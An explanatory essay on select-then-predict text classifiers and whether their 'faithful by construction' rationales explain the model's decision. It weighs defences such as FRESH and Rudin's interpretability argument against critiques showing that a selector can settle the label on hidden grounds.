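# Do faithful-by-construction rationales explain a model's decision?

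## How a select-then-predict model works and what its guarantee says

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a very large number of arithmetic steps involving every word of the input, and nobody can tell from those steps why the text got its label. This is a problem when people act on the label, for instance in choosing a medical treatment. One response, now ten years old, is to build the classifier so that people can see part of how it computes the label.

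A select-then-predict model is a classifier with two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, and a predictor receives only those words and gives the label. The selected words are called the rationale, and the user sees them as the explanation of the label. The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, and researchers still build on it. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use it for film reviews and images. Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, use a related design to classify collections of text that run to nearly a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "explanatory guarantees".

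Papers on these models often call the rationale faithful by construction, meaning it was provably the predictor's only input. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the rationale an explanation of the model's decision, and much of the disagreement is about how the selector and the predictor work together.

### From text to label

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, made up a one-line film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model has to label it positive or negative. The selector reads all thirteen words and gives each a 1 (pass it on) or a 0 (hold it back). Here only the ninth word, "disappointed", gets a 1. The resulting row of digits, 0000000010000, is the mask. Applying the mask to the review leaves only "disappointed", which is the rationale. The predictor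 reads that word and outputs "negative", which is wrong because the reviewer rather liked the film. The user sees the label and the review with "disappointed" highlighted.

Jacovi and Goldberg write the whole process as one formula:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is the input, a sequence of n words, each stored as a list of numbers called an embedding. The selector m_s is a function that takes the whole input and returns a mask of n zeros and ones. The sign ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication, which leaves a word with a 1 unchanged and turns a word with a 0 into a list of zeros. The predictor m_p is a function that takes the masked text and returns a label. The user runs m, the composite of the two. The input x occurs twice on the right-hand side because the selector gets the complete text and the predictor gets a masked copy.

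Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that, in modern language networks, the numbers representing a word in the middle of the computation may already contain information from any other word in the text. The multiplication therefore has to happen early. If the mask were applied later, the numbers for "disappointed" could still contain information about "Iran". Dai and Goebel apply the mask to the raw embeddings, before the predictor combines them, so that it builds up its context from the selected words alone. The held-back words are replaced by zeros, which preserve information about where the selected words stood in the text. Jain and colleagues instead train their predictor on the extracted snippets.

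The pieces need not be single words. Dai and Goebel's image models select small square patches of a picture. Cadigan and colleagues cut a long document into overlapping windows, mostly of 256 tokens, score every window, and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the final classifier. The user then has a few passages to check instead of a whole archive.

### Training both parts together

The training data usually consist of texts and their correct labels, with no marks showing which words the selector should pick. Lei and colleagues therefore trained the two parts jointly. Their main test used about 1.5 million beer reviews in which drinkers gave star ratings for look, smell and other aspects. The model had to predict the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

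For each review the selector computes a probability of selection for every word. The training program then draws a mask z at random according to those probabilities, hands the masked text to the predictor, and works out a cost:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖m_p(z ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared distance between the prediction and the true rating y. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, which is high when the selected words are scattered. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties. In the film review, a mask that selects "interesting", "disappointed" and "short" switches four times, while a mask that selects the run "only disappointed that" switches twice. Both select three words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ at twice λ₁ for the beer reviews, which would make the total penalty 11λ₁ for the scattered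 mask and 7λ₁ for the run. The scattered mask would have to reduce the squared error by 4λ₁ to make up the difference.

What the training minimises is the expected cost, that is, the average over all possible masks, each weighted by the probability p(z | x) that the selector gives it, added up over all training examples:

minimise Σ E[cost(z, x, y)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

This average has too many terms to compute exactly. A review of thirteen words has 8,192 possible masks, and for a review of about 145 words, the average length of the beer reviews, the number of masks is 44 digits long. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the average from a few masks sampled per review. The gradient (the direction in which to adjust the selector's internal numbers) is the average of the cost times the gradient of log p(z | x). In effect, each update lowers the probability of a sampled mask in proportion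 to its cost, so lower-cost masks become more likely relative to higher-cost ones. The predictor learns from the same samples in the usual way.

Training favors masks that select few words, keep them grouped together, and let the current predictor come close to the right answer. The loss has no term for whether those words are the ones that led the selector to choose them.

Joint training is also difficult. The selector can learn only from the predictor's successes, and the predictor can learn only from what the selector passes to it, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, note that random sampling makes learning slow and unstable, and that one part may adapt too quickly to the other's poor early output and never recover. Jain and colleagues found that jointly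 trained models tended to end up selecting everything or nothing.

Later versions have mostly replaced the sampling estimate with a smoother approximation. Dai and Goebel, for example, use a hard mask of zeros and ones to compute the prediction but treat its values as continuous when computing the gradient. They also penalise the squared gap between the number of selected words and a target, such as 10 per cent of the text. Their largest language model labelled IMDB film reviews correctly 91.2 per cent of the time from about a tenth of the words, against 91.4 per cent for the same kind of network reading the full text. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that they sorted into twenty classes, from 94.7 to 83.0 per cent when the predictor saw only 15 per cent of each image. Pictures may have no equivalent of the few phrases that often contain a film review's verdict.

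### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH (short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has three steps.

First, they train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to score each word's importance. The scores may come from attention weights, which regulate how much one position in the network draws on another, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Second, an extractor selects either the k highest-scoring words, wherever they appear, or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score. The extractor can be a fixed rule or another trained network. Third, they train a new classifier on the extracted words alone, and this classifier gives the final label. If the extractor kept 30 per cent of the words, the final classifier would receive four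 words of the thirteen-word review.

The formula above still applies. The first classifier and the extractor make up the selector m_s, and the last classifier is the predictor m_p.

FRESH worked better than joint training on most of the five datasets that Jain and colleagues tried. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses and averages over the labels; a perfect score is 1. On long film reviews, the best versions of FRESH scored 0.94 using 30 per cent of the words. A full-text classifier scored 0.95, and the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues scored 0.83 to 0.87. The loss was larger on single sentences from film reviews, where FRESH used 20 per cent of the words and scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full-text classifier.

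By then, researchers had good grounds to doubt that attention weights reveal how a network reaches its output. Jain and colleagues accept this doubt but argue that it is not a problem here, because the weights are only used to select words. Whatever the quality of the weights, the final classifier receives only the selected words, so they say the rationale remains faithful "with respect to" the predictor.

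### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show why the distinction matters with the example of a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Dai and Goebel imagine a model that, because of skewed training data, diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. A rationale consisting of the hospital's name would be faithful, but a doctor would find it absurd.

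Comparing a model's highlights with human annotations measures their plausibility. Lei and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the words their model selected to support a rating for a beer's appearance were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for a model that picked words by attention. This is good evidence that the highlights are where a reader would expect, but it doesn't establish how the model reached its rating.

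Two further properties, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, concern how much of the relevant text the rationale captures. A rationale is sufficient if it alone yields the same prediction as the whole input. It is comprehensive if it contains all the relevant input, leaving little predictive text outside it. For example, if a review contains the word "terrible" twice, one "terrible" may be sufficient, but it is not comprehensive because the other remains outside the rationale.

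DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for comparing rationales, turned both properties into scores. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that a model gives to its predicted label j on the full text x, and r for the rationale. Then

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the review with the rationale removed. The sufficiency score is the drop from 0.90 to 0.85, or 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is the drop from 0.90 to 0.40, or 0.50. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

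*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) defines the same two properties without reference to any particular model's output. Under its definitions, a rationale is sufficient if the true labels have the same probabilities given the rationale as given the whole text. It is comprehensive if the leftover text leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least some fixed margin. A rationale can satisfy one version of a property and not the other, because a text may contain evidence that a given model has never learned to use.

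These scores measure faithfulness only indirectly, because nobody can observe a network's decision process directly. The available substitutes rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models, so a recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still treats checking faithfulness as an open problem. Select-then-predict models seemed to be an exception. DeYoung and colleagues regarded them as "inherently faithful" because one knows which snippets the predictor used. For these models, they reported only accuracy and agreement with human annotators, and did not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

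### The guarantee and its limit

What one knows can be put exactly. Take any mask z, and any two texts x and x′ that have the same words wherever z has a 1. Then z ⊙ x and z ⊙ x′ are identical, and therefore

m_p(z ⊙ x) = m_p(z ⊙ x′)

If the mask is held fixed, changing the unselected words cannot change the output. The proof uses only the fact that a fixed function always gives the same output for the same input. The guarantee holds for a predictor of any size and complexity and for every input, whereas a test can cover only a sample. This is a large part of why its defenders value it.

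The guarantee is that the predictor used nothing outside the rationale. The predictor may still have ignored some of what was inside, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than Dai and Goebel's description of it, which is that the selected features "are actually the features used for the prediction". The guarantee is also less informative the longer the rationale is. A selector that passes on the entire text satisfies it but explains nothing, so its usefulness depends heavily on the penalties on length.

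The more important condition is that the mask stays fixed. In actual use, the selector computes a new mask from all the words in each input. Suppose someone changes "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the film review. "Iran" was not in the rationale, so with the old mask the predictor would still receive "disappointed" and output "negative". But in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the word "Iran" is closely associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the edit turns the model's output positive. The selector might, for instance, now pass "interesting" to the predictor.

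| Review | Source of the mask | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with "Iran" | Selector reads this review | "disappointed" | Negative |
| "Iran" changed to "Hawaii" | Kept from the original | "disappointed" | Negative |
| "Iran" changed to "Hawaii" | Selector reads the edited review | "interesting" | Positive |

The guarantee covers the second row. The third row does not contradict it, because the mask there is different. The edited text x′ produces the output m_p(m_s(x′) ⊙ x′), which must equal the original output only if m_s(x′) is the same mask as m_s(x). An input word can thus affect the label either by being among the words the predictor reads or by influencing which words those are, and the guarantee does not cover the second case. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that the selector in this example has already made the decision.

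The example is invented, but masks in trained models do shift with small edits. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested two select-then-predict models that rated sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. One was trained with the sampling method of Lei and colleagues. The other used continuous weights between 0 and 1, and counted a word as selected if its weight was above zero. The researchers replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "narrative" for "story", and looked only at edits that left the predicted label unchanged. The mask changed in 23 per cent of cases for the first model and 34 per cent for the second. In the second model, more than 70 per cent of the changes fell on words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away. The study shows that the selection depends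 on words elsewhere in the sentence, but because it excluded edits that changed the label, it doesn't show how often the label changes along with the mask.

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen and colleagues (2022) inserted distracting or misleading text into the input at test time and recorded the effect on both the rationale and the final answer. When the selector left out the inserted text, the predictor never received it, and the models were significantly more robust. But the selectors did not leave it out reliably, and their success depended on the text's wording and position in the input.

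The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole model. Jain and colleagues, whose title popularized the phrase "by construction", acknowledge this. They can identify the part of the document that informed a classification, but their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected".

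## The case that the selected text is a faithful explanation

Defenders of select-then-predict models mostly accept that the selector's choice goes unexplained. They value the design because it supports an exact claim about the predictor, which most other methods of explaining neural networks do not. Some also want to find the evidence in a text, regardless of what a particular model does with it.

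### Ruling words out

In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee about unselected words "certification of exclusion" and consider it the design's main advantage. Later papers also use the phrase, including *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023).

Researchers often display attention weights as highlights over a text. These highlights look much like a rationale, but a faintly highlighted word may still matter. Suppose a network adds up one number per word, each multiplied by its attention weight, and a high total means "negative". If "disappointed" has a weight of 0.98 and a value of 0.5, it adds 0.49. If "Iran" has a weight of 0.02 and a value of 50, it adds 1. The highlights would make "disappointed" look like the reason, although "Iran" contributed twice as much. Heatmaps based on gradients have a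 related weakness, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's numbers, not the effect of removing the word. A mask of zeros and ones avoids both problems because zero times any value is zero.

This is most useful when someone needs to know that a model did not use something. Jain and colleagues give the example of gender. Suppose a select-then-predict model screens job applications, and the applicant's name, the word "she" and a mention of a women's football club all fall outside the rationale. An auditor can be sure that the predictor did not receive them, without understanding anything about the network. If the football club is inside the rationale, the auditor can see that too and ask about it.

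We can be sure the predictor didn't use the unselected text only if it never receives that text. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system that extracts whole sentences relevant to a list of features, then makes its prediction with a separate classifier. In one version the classifier receives only those sentences, and in another it also receives the full report. A reader can trace each sentence to its place in the report in both versions, but only the first rules out the possibility that the classifier used the rest of the report.

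Yu and colleagues also found a mathematical reason why it is difficult to train the selector and predictor jointly. Take a text of two sentences, and let π be the probability that the selector picks the first. If the predictor's average loss is ℓ₁ on the first sentence and ℓ₂ on the second, the expected loss is

πℓ₁ + (1 − π)ℓ₂

For a fixed predictor, this is a straight line in π. Each possible predictor has its own line, and the best predictor at any π is the one whose line is lowest there. The lowest parts of these lines form a curve that bulges upward, so its low points are at the ends, where the selector always picks the same sentence. Training can settle at the wrong end. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the loss is 1 if the selector and predictor have both settled on the more informative sentence and 2 if both have settled on the other. If they have settled on the less informative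 sentence, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so neither can lower the loss by changing alone.

The guarantee holds for this trapped model too. The user would correctly learn that the predictor ignored the better sentence, but the rationale would be poor evidence for the label. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) make a similar distinction in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, where they say the guarantee does not ensure that the rationale is a plausible explanation.

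Soft attention is easier to train, at least under certain assumptions. However, its best solution usually gives some weight to both sentences, because the predictor then has more information, so it excludes neither. Yu and colleagues use an attention-based predictor to guide training, then discard it and keep the predictor that reads only the selected text, which suggests how much they value the certificate.

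### Faithful to the final classifier

Jain and colleagues limit their claim about FRESH, which trains its parts separately, to the final classifier. The importance scores, they write, "need not faithfully identify features that actually informed" the first classifier's predictions. The final classifier still reads only the selected text, however that text was chosen.

Whether the snippet is a faithful explanation depends partly on the definition. Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used. The snippet meets that standard for the final classifier, though it may include some words the classifier ignored. Jacovi and Goldberg use a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to represent the model's reasoning process. The snippet does not do this even for the final classifier, and Jain and colleagues say they do not clearly understand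 how that classifier uses it.

The remaining step for this limited claim is to show that a classifier can work well from the snippets. The table gives the macro F1 score for the best version of each method, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
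| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Answers to reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The comparison slightly favours FRESH because it had four versions to choose from, while the jointly trained model had two. But FRESH was also much steadier. On single sentences, its best version scored between 0.80 and 0.82 in every run, while the jointly trained model ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. For film reviews and reading questions, restricting the classifier to a snippet barely lowered its score. This matters for the defence because few people would accept a certified model that was much less accurate.

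Jain and colleagues then replaced the final classifier with people. They took 100 test examples from each of two tasks, film reviews and reading questions, and showed only the selected words to three online workers, whose majority label counted as the answer. They compared runs of consecutive words with words scattered through the text, and included randomly chosen words as a baseline. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

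| Source of the words | Film reviews, run | Film reviews, scattered | Reading questions, run | Reading questions, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Lei and colleagues | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |
| FRESH | 92 | 87 | 69 | 65 |

With passages that other people had marked as relevant, the workers got 99 per cent right on the film reviews and 87 per cent on the reading questions. Random runs of words did surprisingly well, giving 84 per cent accuracy on the film reviews. FRESH improved on them by only eight points there and four on the reading questions. The benefit on film reviews was clearer with scattered words, where FRESH beat random selection by 22 points. Workers also rated the selected runs as easier to read than the scattered words.

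Jain and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility and rightly separate it from their claim of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The system would help people make better decisions, because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

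### Interpretable from the start

Rudin (2019) makes the broader argument for building explanations into models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She focuses on decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where developers often build a complicated model and then train a second one to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, or nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10 per cent of cases.

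Even an explanatory model that closely agrees with the original might not explain its decisions, since two models can produce the same outputs from different features. In US crime data, race is correlated with age and criminal history. An explanatory model might therefore attribute a forecast to race when the original model computed it from age and criminal history.

Rudin prefers models whose explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes for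 certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Select-then-predict models follow part of this advice. The rationale is a step in the computation, not a second model's approximation of it, so the objection about imperfect agreement does not apply to the predictor. Forcing the predictor to work from a fifth of the words is also a constraint, and Rudin's definition of an interpretable model is fairly broad. She requires the model to be "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects the structure of the subject, and she allows for a spectrum from full transparency to light constraints.

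But a select-then-predict model is at best partly interpretable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, generally prefer models whose whole calculation a person can follow, at least for data in tables. They compare a heatmap to an estate agent who says that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard, but doesn't say how. An interpretable agent would show how the roof and backyard compare with those of similar houses, and how the comparison led to the price. A rationale is much like the first agent's answer, except that the buyer also knows the final pricing step didn't use anything else, such as the kitchen. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes rationales as a way to ensure that models "reveal how they use any available features", which claims too much, because a rationale shows only which words were available to the predictor,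 not how it used them.

Rudin accepts some neural networks. One that she helped develop identifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species and picks the highest total. The similarities still come from an ordinary deep network, so Rudin evidently tolerates some opacity early in the process. A defender of select-then-predict models could argue that an opaque selector should be acceptable too. The argument is weaker for the predictor, because a person can check the bird classifier's last step by addition, while the last step in most select-then-predict models is another deep network.

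Other researchers doubt that any design should be trusted for its form alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise" and want such models to face the same tests as explanations produced afterwards. They point out that attention was once considered inherently interpretable too. *No silver bullet* adds that even the explanation a person reads off simple rules may contain superfluous conditions. For a 30-year-old man with five prior offences, the explanation read off Rudin's list would be that he is not 18 to 20, that he is not 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and that he has more than three. Only the last condition matters, because everyone with more than three offences gets the same forecast regardless of age.

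These objections weaken the case for trusting a design because it is called faithful, but they also make it less reasonable to reject select-then-predict models for not explaining a decision completely. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful interpretation will probably never be found, and they recommend asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. By that standard, an exact guarantee about one part of the model has some value, and the amount depends on how much that part contributes to the decision.

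### Evidence for the label

A rationale can also have a purpose other than explaining a model. *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls the framework "data-centric", meaning that it should explain the connection between a text and its true label rather than the output of a specific model. If a drinker gave a beer a high rating for appearance, the rationale should be the part of the review that supports the rating. Developers could also clean their training data by keeping only such passages, so that a new model would not be trained on the irrelevant text.

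Let Z be the selected text, Y the true label and Ŷ the predictor's output. The ideal selector would minimise H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading Z. This quantity does not depend on any model, but nobody can compute it directly. Training minimises the predictor's cross-entropy instead, which has two parts:

H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z) = H(Y | Z) + D_KL(P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z))

The last term measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for that text. It biases the selector towards text the predictor already handles well. Suppose the best passage leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 but has an error of 0.5, because the predictor was rarely trained on such passages. Its total is 0.7. A more familiar passage with an uncertainty of 0.3 and an error of 0.1 has a total of 0.4. The selector will choose the familiar passage, although it is worse evidence.

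Liu and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. On beer reviews, after about 100 passes through the training data, the selector was changing only about two words per review between updates. On hotel reviews, the predictor was sometimes much less accurate on passages that people had marked as relevant than on the selector's own choices. They infer that the predictor had fitted those choices too closely. This inference depends on the assumption that the human markings are the most informative text, which is reasonable for hotel reviews but would be less safe on tasks where people miss the relevant patterns.

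Their remedy is to randomly swap some of the selected words for unselected words from the same text during training. Each selected word usually has a 30 per cent chance of being swapped, so about six out of 20 would change each time. The predictor therefore learns from selections similar to the current one. Training it on completely random selections failed because some 82 per cent of the words in the reviews of beer appearance are irrelevant to the label. The swaps stop after training, so the predictor is still guaranteed to see none of the unselected words.

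Liu and colleagues tested the method on six sets of beer and hotel reviews, using an F1 score out of 100 to measure how well the selected text overlapped with human markings. The method beat standard joint training on all six sets, by 1.2 to 8.7 points. The largest gain, from 51.2 to 59.9, was on reviews of how beer feels in the mouth. The paper's headline figure of "up to 6.6%" comes from the same reviews but compares the method with that of Storek and colleagues. The strongest competitor on those reviews scored 55.8, 4.1 points behind the method. Across the six sets, the method led the best competitor by 0.9 to 4.9 points, and the smaller leads are within the variation between training runs.

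If the aim were to explain the model, overlap with human markings would show only plausibility. It is a sensible measure for finding evidence, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is imperfect. They also note that their method considers correlation, not causation, so it could select a phrase that merely tends to accompany good ratings. They still say that the framework ensures faithfulness to the model's prediction, so they have not entirely given up the usual claim. Whether the data-centric aim answers the critics depends on which decision the user wanted explained.

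### What the defence claims about the selector

To guarantee that the predictor did not use the excluded words, the selector only has to pass the predictor a fixed set of words and no others. A selector that chose words at random would meet this requirement. In the job application example, the auditor knows that the predictor did not read "she", but the selector did read it and may have passed on a different part of the application because of it.

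Jain and colleagues claim only that a classifier can predict accurately from the snippets their selector finds, and their results largely support this. However, their first classifier has already learned to predict the label from the full text, and they do not say how much its prediction affects which words score highly.

Rudin's standard applies to a whole model, so someone who adopts it also has to ask how the selector works. Liu and colleagues require the selector to find the most informative text. But this requirement concerns only the result, so a selector could meet it by finding the right passage for the wrong reason.

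Brinner and Zarrieß describe the original design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". None of these arguments establishes that the selected words are responsible for the whole model's label, and Brinner and Zarrieß go on to list cases in which the selector in effect determines the label before the predictor processes any text.

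## The case that the selector makes the decision

Critics of select-then-predict models accept the guarantee about the predictor. Their objection is that the selector may have settled the label before the predictor receives a single word. The argument has four premises:

1. The selector reads the whole text and is powerful enough to work out the label.
2. It can then pass on words that lead the predictor to that label.
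3. Training does not prevent this and sometimes rewards it.
4. When this happens, the rationale does not show why the text got its label.

If all four are true, a rationale can be faithful by construction and still not explain the model's decision.

Few people would dispute that the selector is powerful enough to make the decision. It is usually the same kind of network as an ordinary classifier, and Brinner and Zarrieß describe the original method as training it to choose rationales that help the predictor give the correct label. The exceptions would be a selector too simple to classify texts, such as a fixed list of sentiment words, or one that had never been trained on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a selector that only summarises and has no access to the task, but they say that no model at the time had one. The other premises need more argument.

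### A model that decides first

Zheng and colleagues make their case with an imaginary model in three parts:

c′ → s′ → c

Here c′ is an ordinary classifier that reads a whole review and labels it positive or negative. The rule s′ passes on the first word of the review if the label is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier, c, learns to reproduce the label from whatever s′ passes on.

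For the film review about Iran, the rationale would be "Interesting movie" if c′ decided on "negative", and "Interesting" if it decided on "positive". The number of words encodes the label, so the second classifier, c, only has to count them, and the whole model is as accurate as c′. The guarantee also holds, because c received only the rationale. But the words have no connection with the reasons c′ had for its label.

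A user would soon notice that these rationales are odd, so Zheng and colleagues disguise the model. The rule now passes on the three most positive words if c′ decided on "positive", and the three most negative if it decided on "negative". It finds them by comparing each word's embedding with the embeddings of words on prepared lists. The film review might yield "only", "disappointed" and "short" for a negative label, or "interesting", "movie" and "history" for a positive one. c no longer needs a code, because the words mean roughly what a reader would take them to mean. Either rationale would look reasonable beside its label, but which one the user sees depends on c′, and nobody knows how c′ works.

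Because c′ is still visible in this design, the last step is to train a single network, s, to imitate c′ and s′ together, and then discard them both. The remaining model, s → c, looks exactly like a normal select-then-predict model. But since the selection differs for positive and negative labels, s has to compute something equivalent to the label of c′ to imitate them. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn to do this in ordinary training, even if nobody had built c′.

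Zheng and colleagues think the selector should instead be an "unbiased evidence collector", which gathers the relevant words for every label and leaves the predictor to weigh them. In the film review, it would pass on both "interesting" and "disappointed". The usual training loss discourages this, because the second word adds to the length penalty and, if it makes the predictor less sure of the correct label, also increases the error. A developer can check whether one rationale includes both sides, but would have to understand the selector to know that it always collects evidence fairly. Without that understanding, they argue, accepting the rationale is not much different from accepting the label of an ordinary classifier.

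Zheng and colleagues also compare the rationale with the output of an image classifier's second-to-last layer. This output is a list of numbers, again called an embedding, and a simple final layer computes the label from it alone. The final layer has the same guarantee as a predictor, because two pictures with the same embedding always get the same label. Embeddings even have some order that people can recognise, since pictures of similar things tend to have embeddings that are close together. Yet researchers rarely treat the embedding as an explanation, because the part of the network that produced it is a black box. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale should not count as an explanation by default either, even though it consists of words.

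This comparison shows that the guarantee alone is not enough to make something an explanation. But rationales have two advantages over embeddings. The predictor receives only the rationale, so particular words are excluded, whereas the final layer of an image classifier excludes no part of the picture because any pixel may affect any number in the embedding. People can also read a rationale and judge whether it supports the label. Both advantages concern the model's last step, which the critics were not questioning.

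### How "disappointed" can stand in for "Iran"

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar failure, which they call the dominant selector, where the selector decides on grounds it does not show, then passes on text that will lead the predictor to the same answer. In their example, a film review, the selector decides based on the word "Iran" and passes on the word "disappointed".

This could work because the predictor receives only the instances of "disappointed" that the selector passes on. The word is fairly weak evidence in general, since reviewers also write that they were "not disappointed", but the selected instances may be much better evidence than the rest.

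The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word "disappointed".

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Number | Negative | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also contain "Iran" | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Do not contain "Iran" | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62% |

If the selector always passed "disappointed" to the predictor, the word would be 62 per cent reliable as a sign of a negative review. Suppose instead that it passes the word on only when "Iran" is also present, and picks other words from the remaining 80 reviews. The predictor then receives "disappointed" 20 times, and 18 of those reviews are negative. It learns that the word is 90 per cent reliable, which is true of the texts it receives.

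Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" can turn the label positive, even though neither word is ever in the rationale, because the selector then leaves out "disappointed".

The selector makes most of the decision in this example, but not all of it. If half of all reviews are negative, the presence of "disappointed" raises the probability that a review is negative from 50 to 62 per cent, and the selector's choice of that word raises it from 62 to 90. The choice therefore accounts for 28 of the 40 points, and a user who looked at the highlighted word would see the reason for the other 12.

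It is less clear why a selector would pass "disappointed" to the predictor when it could pass "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg assume that its developers trained it to imitate rationales that people had marked, and that people avoid giving a controversial reason such as the country a film is about. Many selectors are trained without human rationales, but the penalty on length can have a similar effect. Suppose that reviews containing "Iran" are negative 75 per cent of the time, and those containing both "Iran" and "disappointed" are negative 90 per cent of the time. Passing "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present would give the predictor 90 per cent reliability with one word. Passing both words would give the same reliability with two, and passing "Iran" whenever it occurs would give only 75 per cent.

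The selector could equally well pass on "Iran" only when "disappointed" is present, since the cost function favours neither approach. Either way, the user sees only one of the two words that mattered. The length penalty produces this result without anything resembling a motive, although Jacovi and Goldberg describe their model as having an incentive to lie.

The process can also start by chance. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two probabilities that earlier work had treated as the same: P(Y | Z), the probability of the label Y given the selected text Z, and P(Y | Z, g), the probability given both that text and the fact that the selector g chose it. The predictor learns the second, which can differ from the first even when Z has no connection with the label in the original data. Suppose every review contains a full stop and half the reviews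 are positive. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews. The predictor can reduce its error by treating a full stop as a mildly positive sign. The selector can then reduce the error further by passing on full stops from positive reviews more often, which makes the sign more reliable. The paper shows a positive beer review whose entire rationale is a full stop, though Liu, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked it.

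People would probably distrust a full stop as a rationale, but they would be less likely to distrust "disappointed". A developer who saw that word beside a wrong negative label would probably conclude that the predictor relied on it too heavily. The obvious remedy would be to add training reviews that say "not disappointed", but the selector might go on using "Iran" as before.

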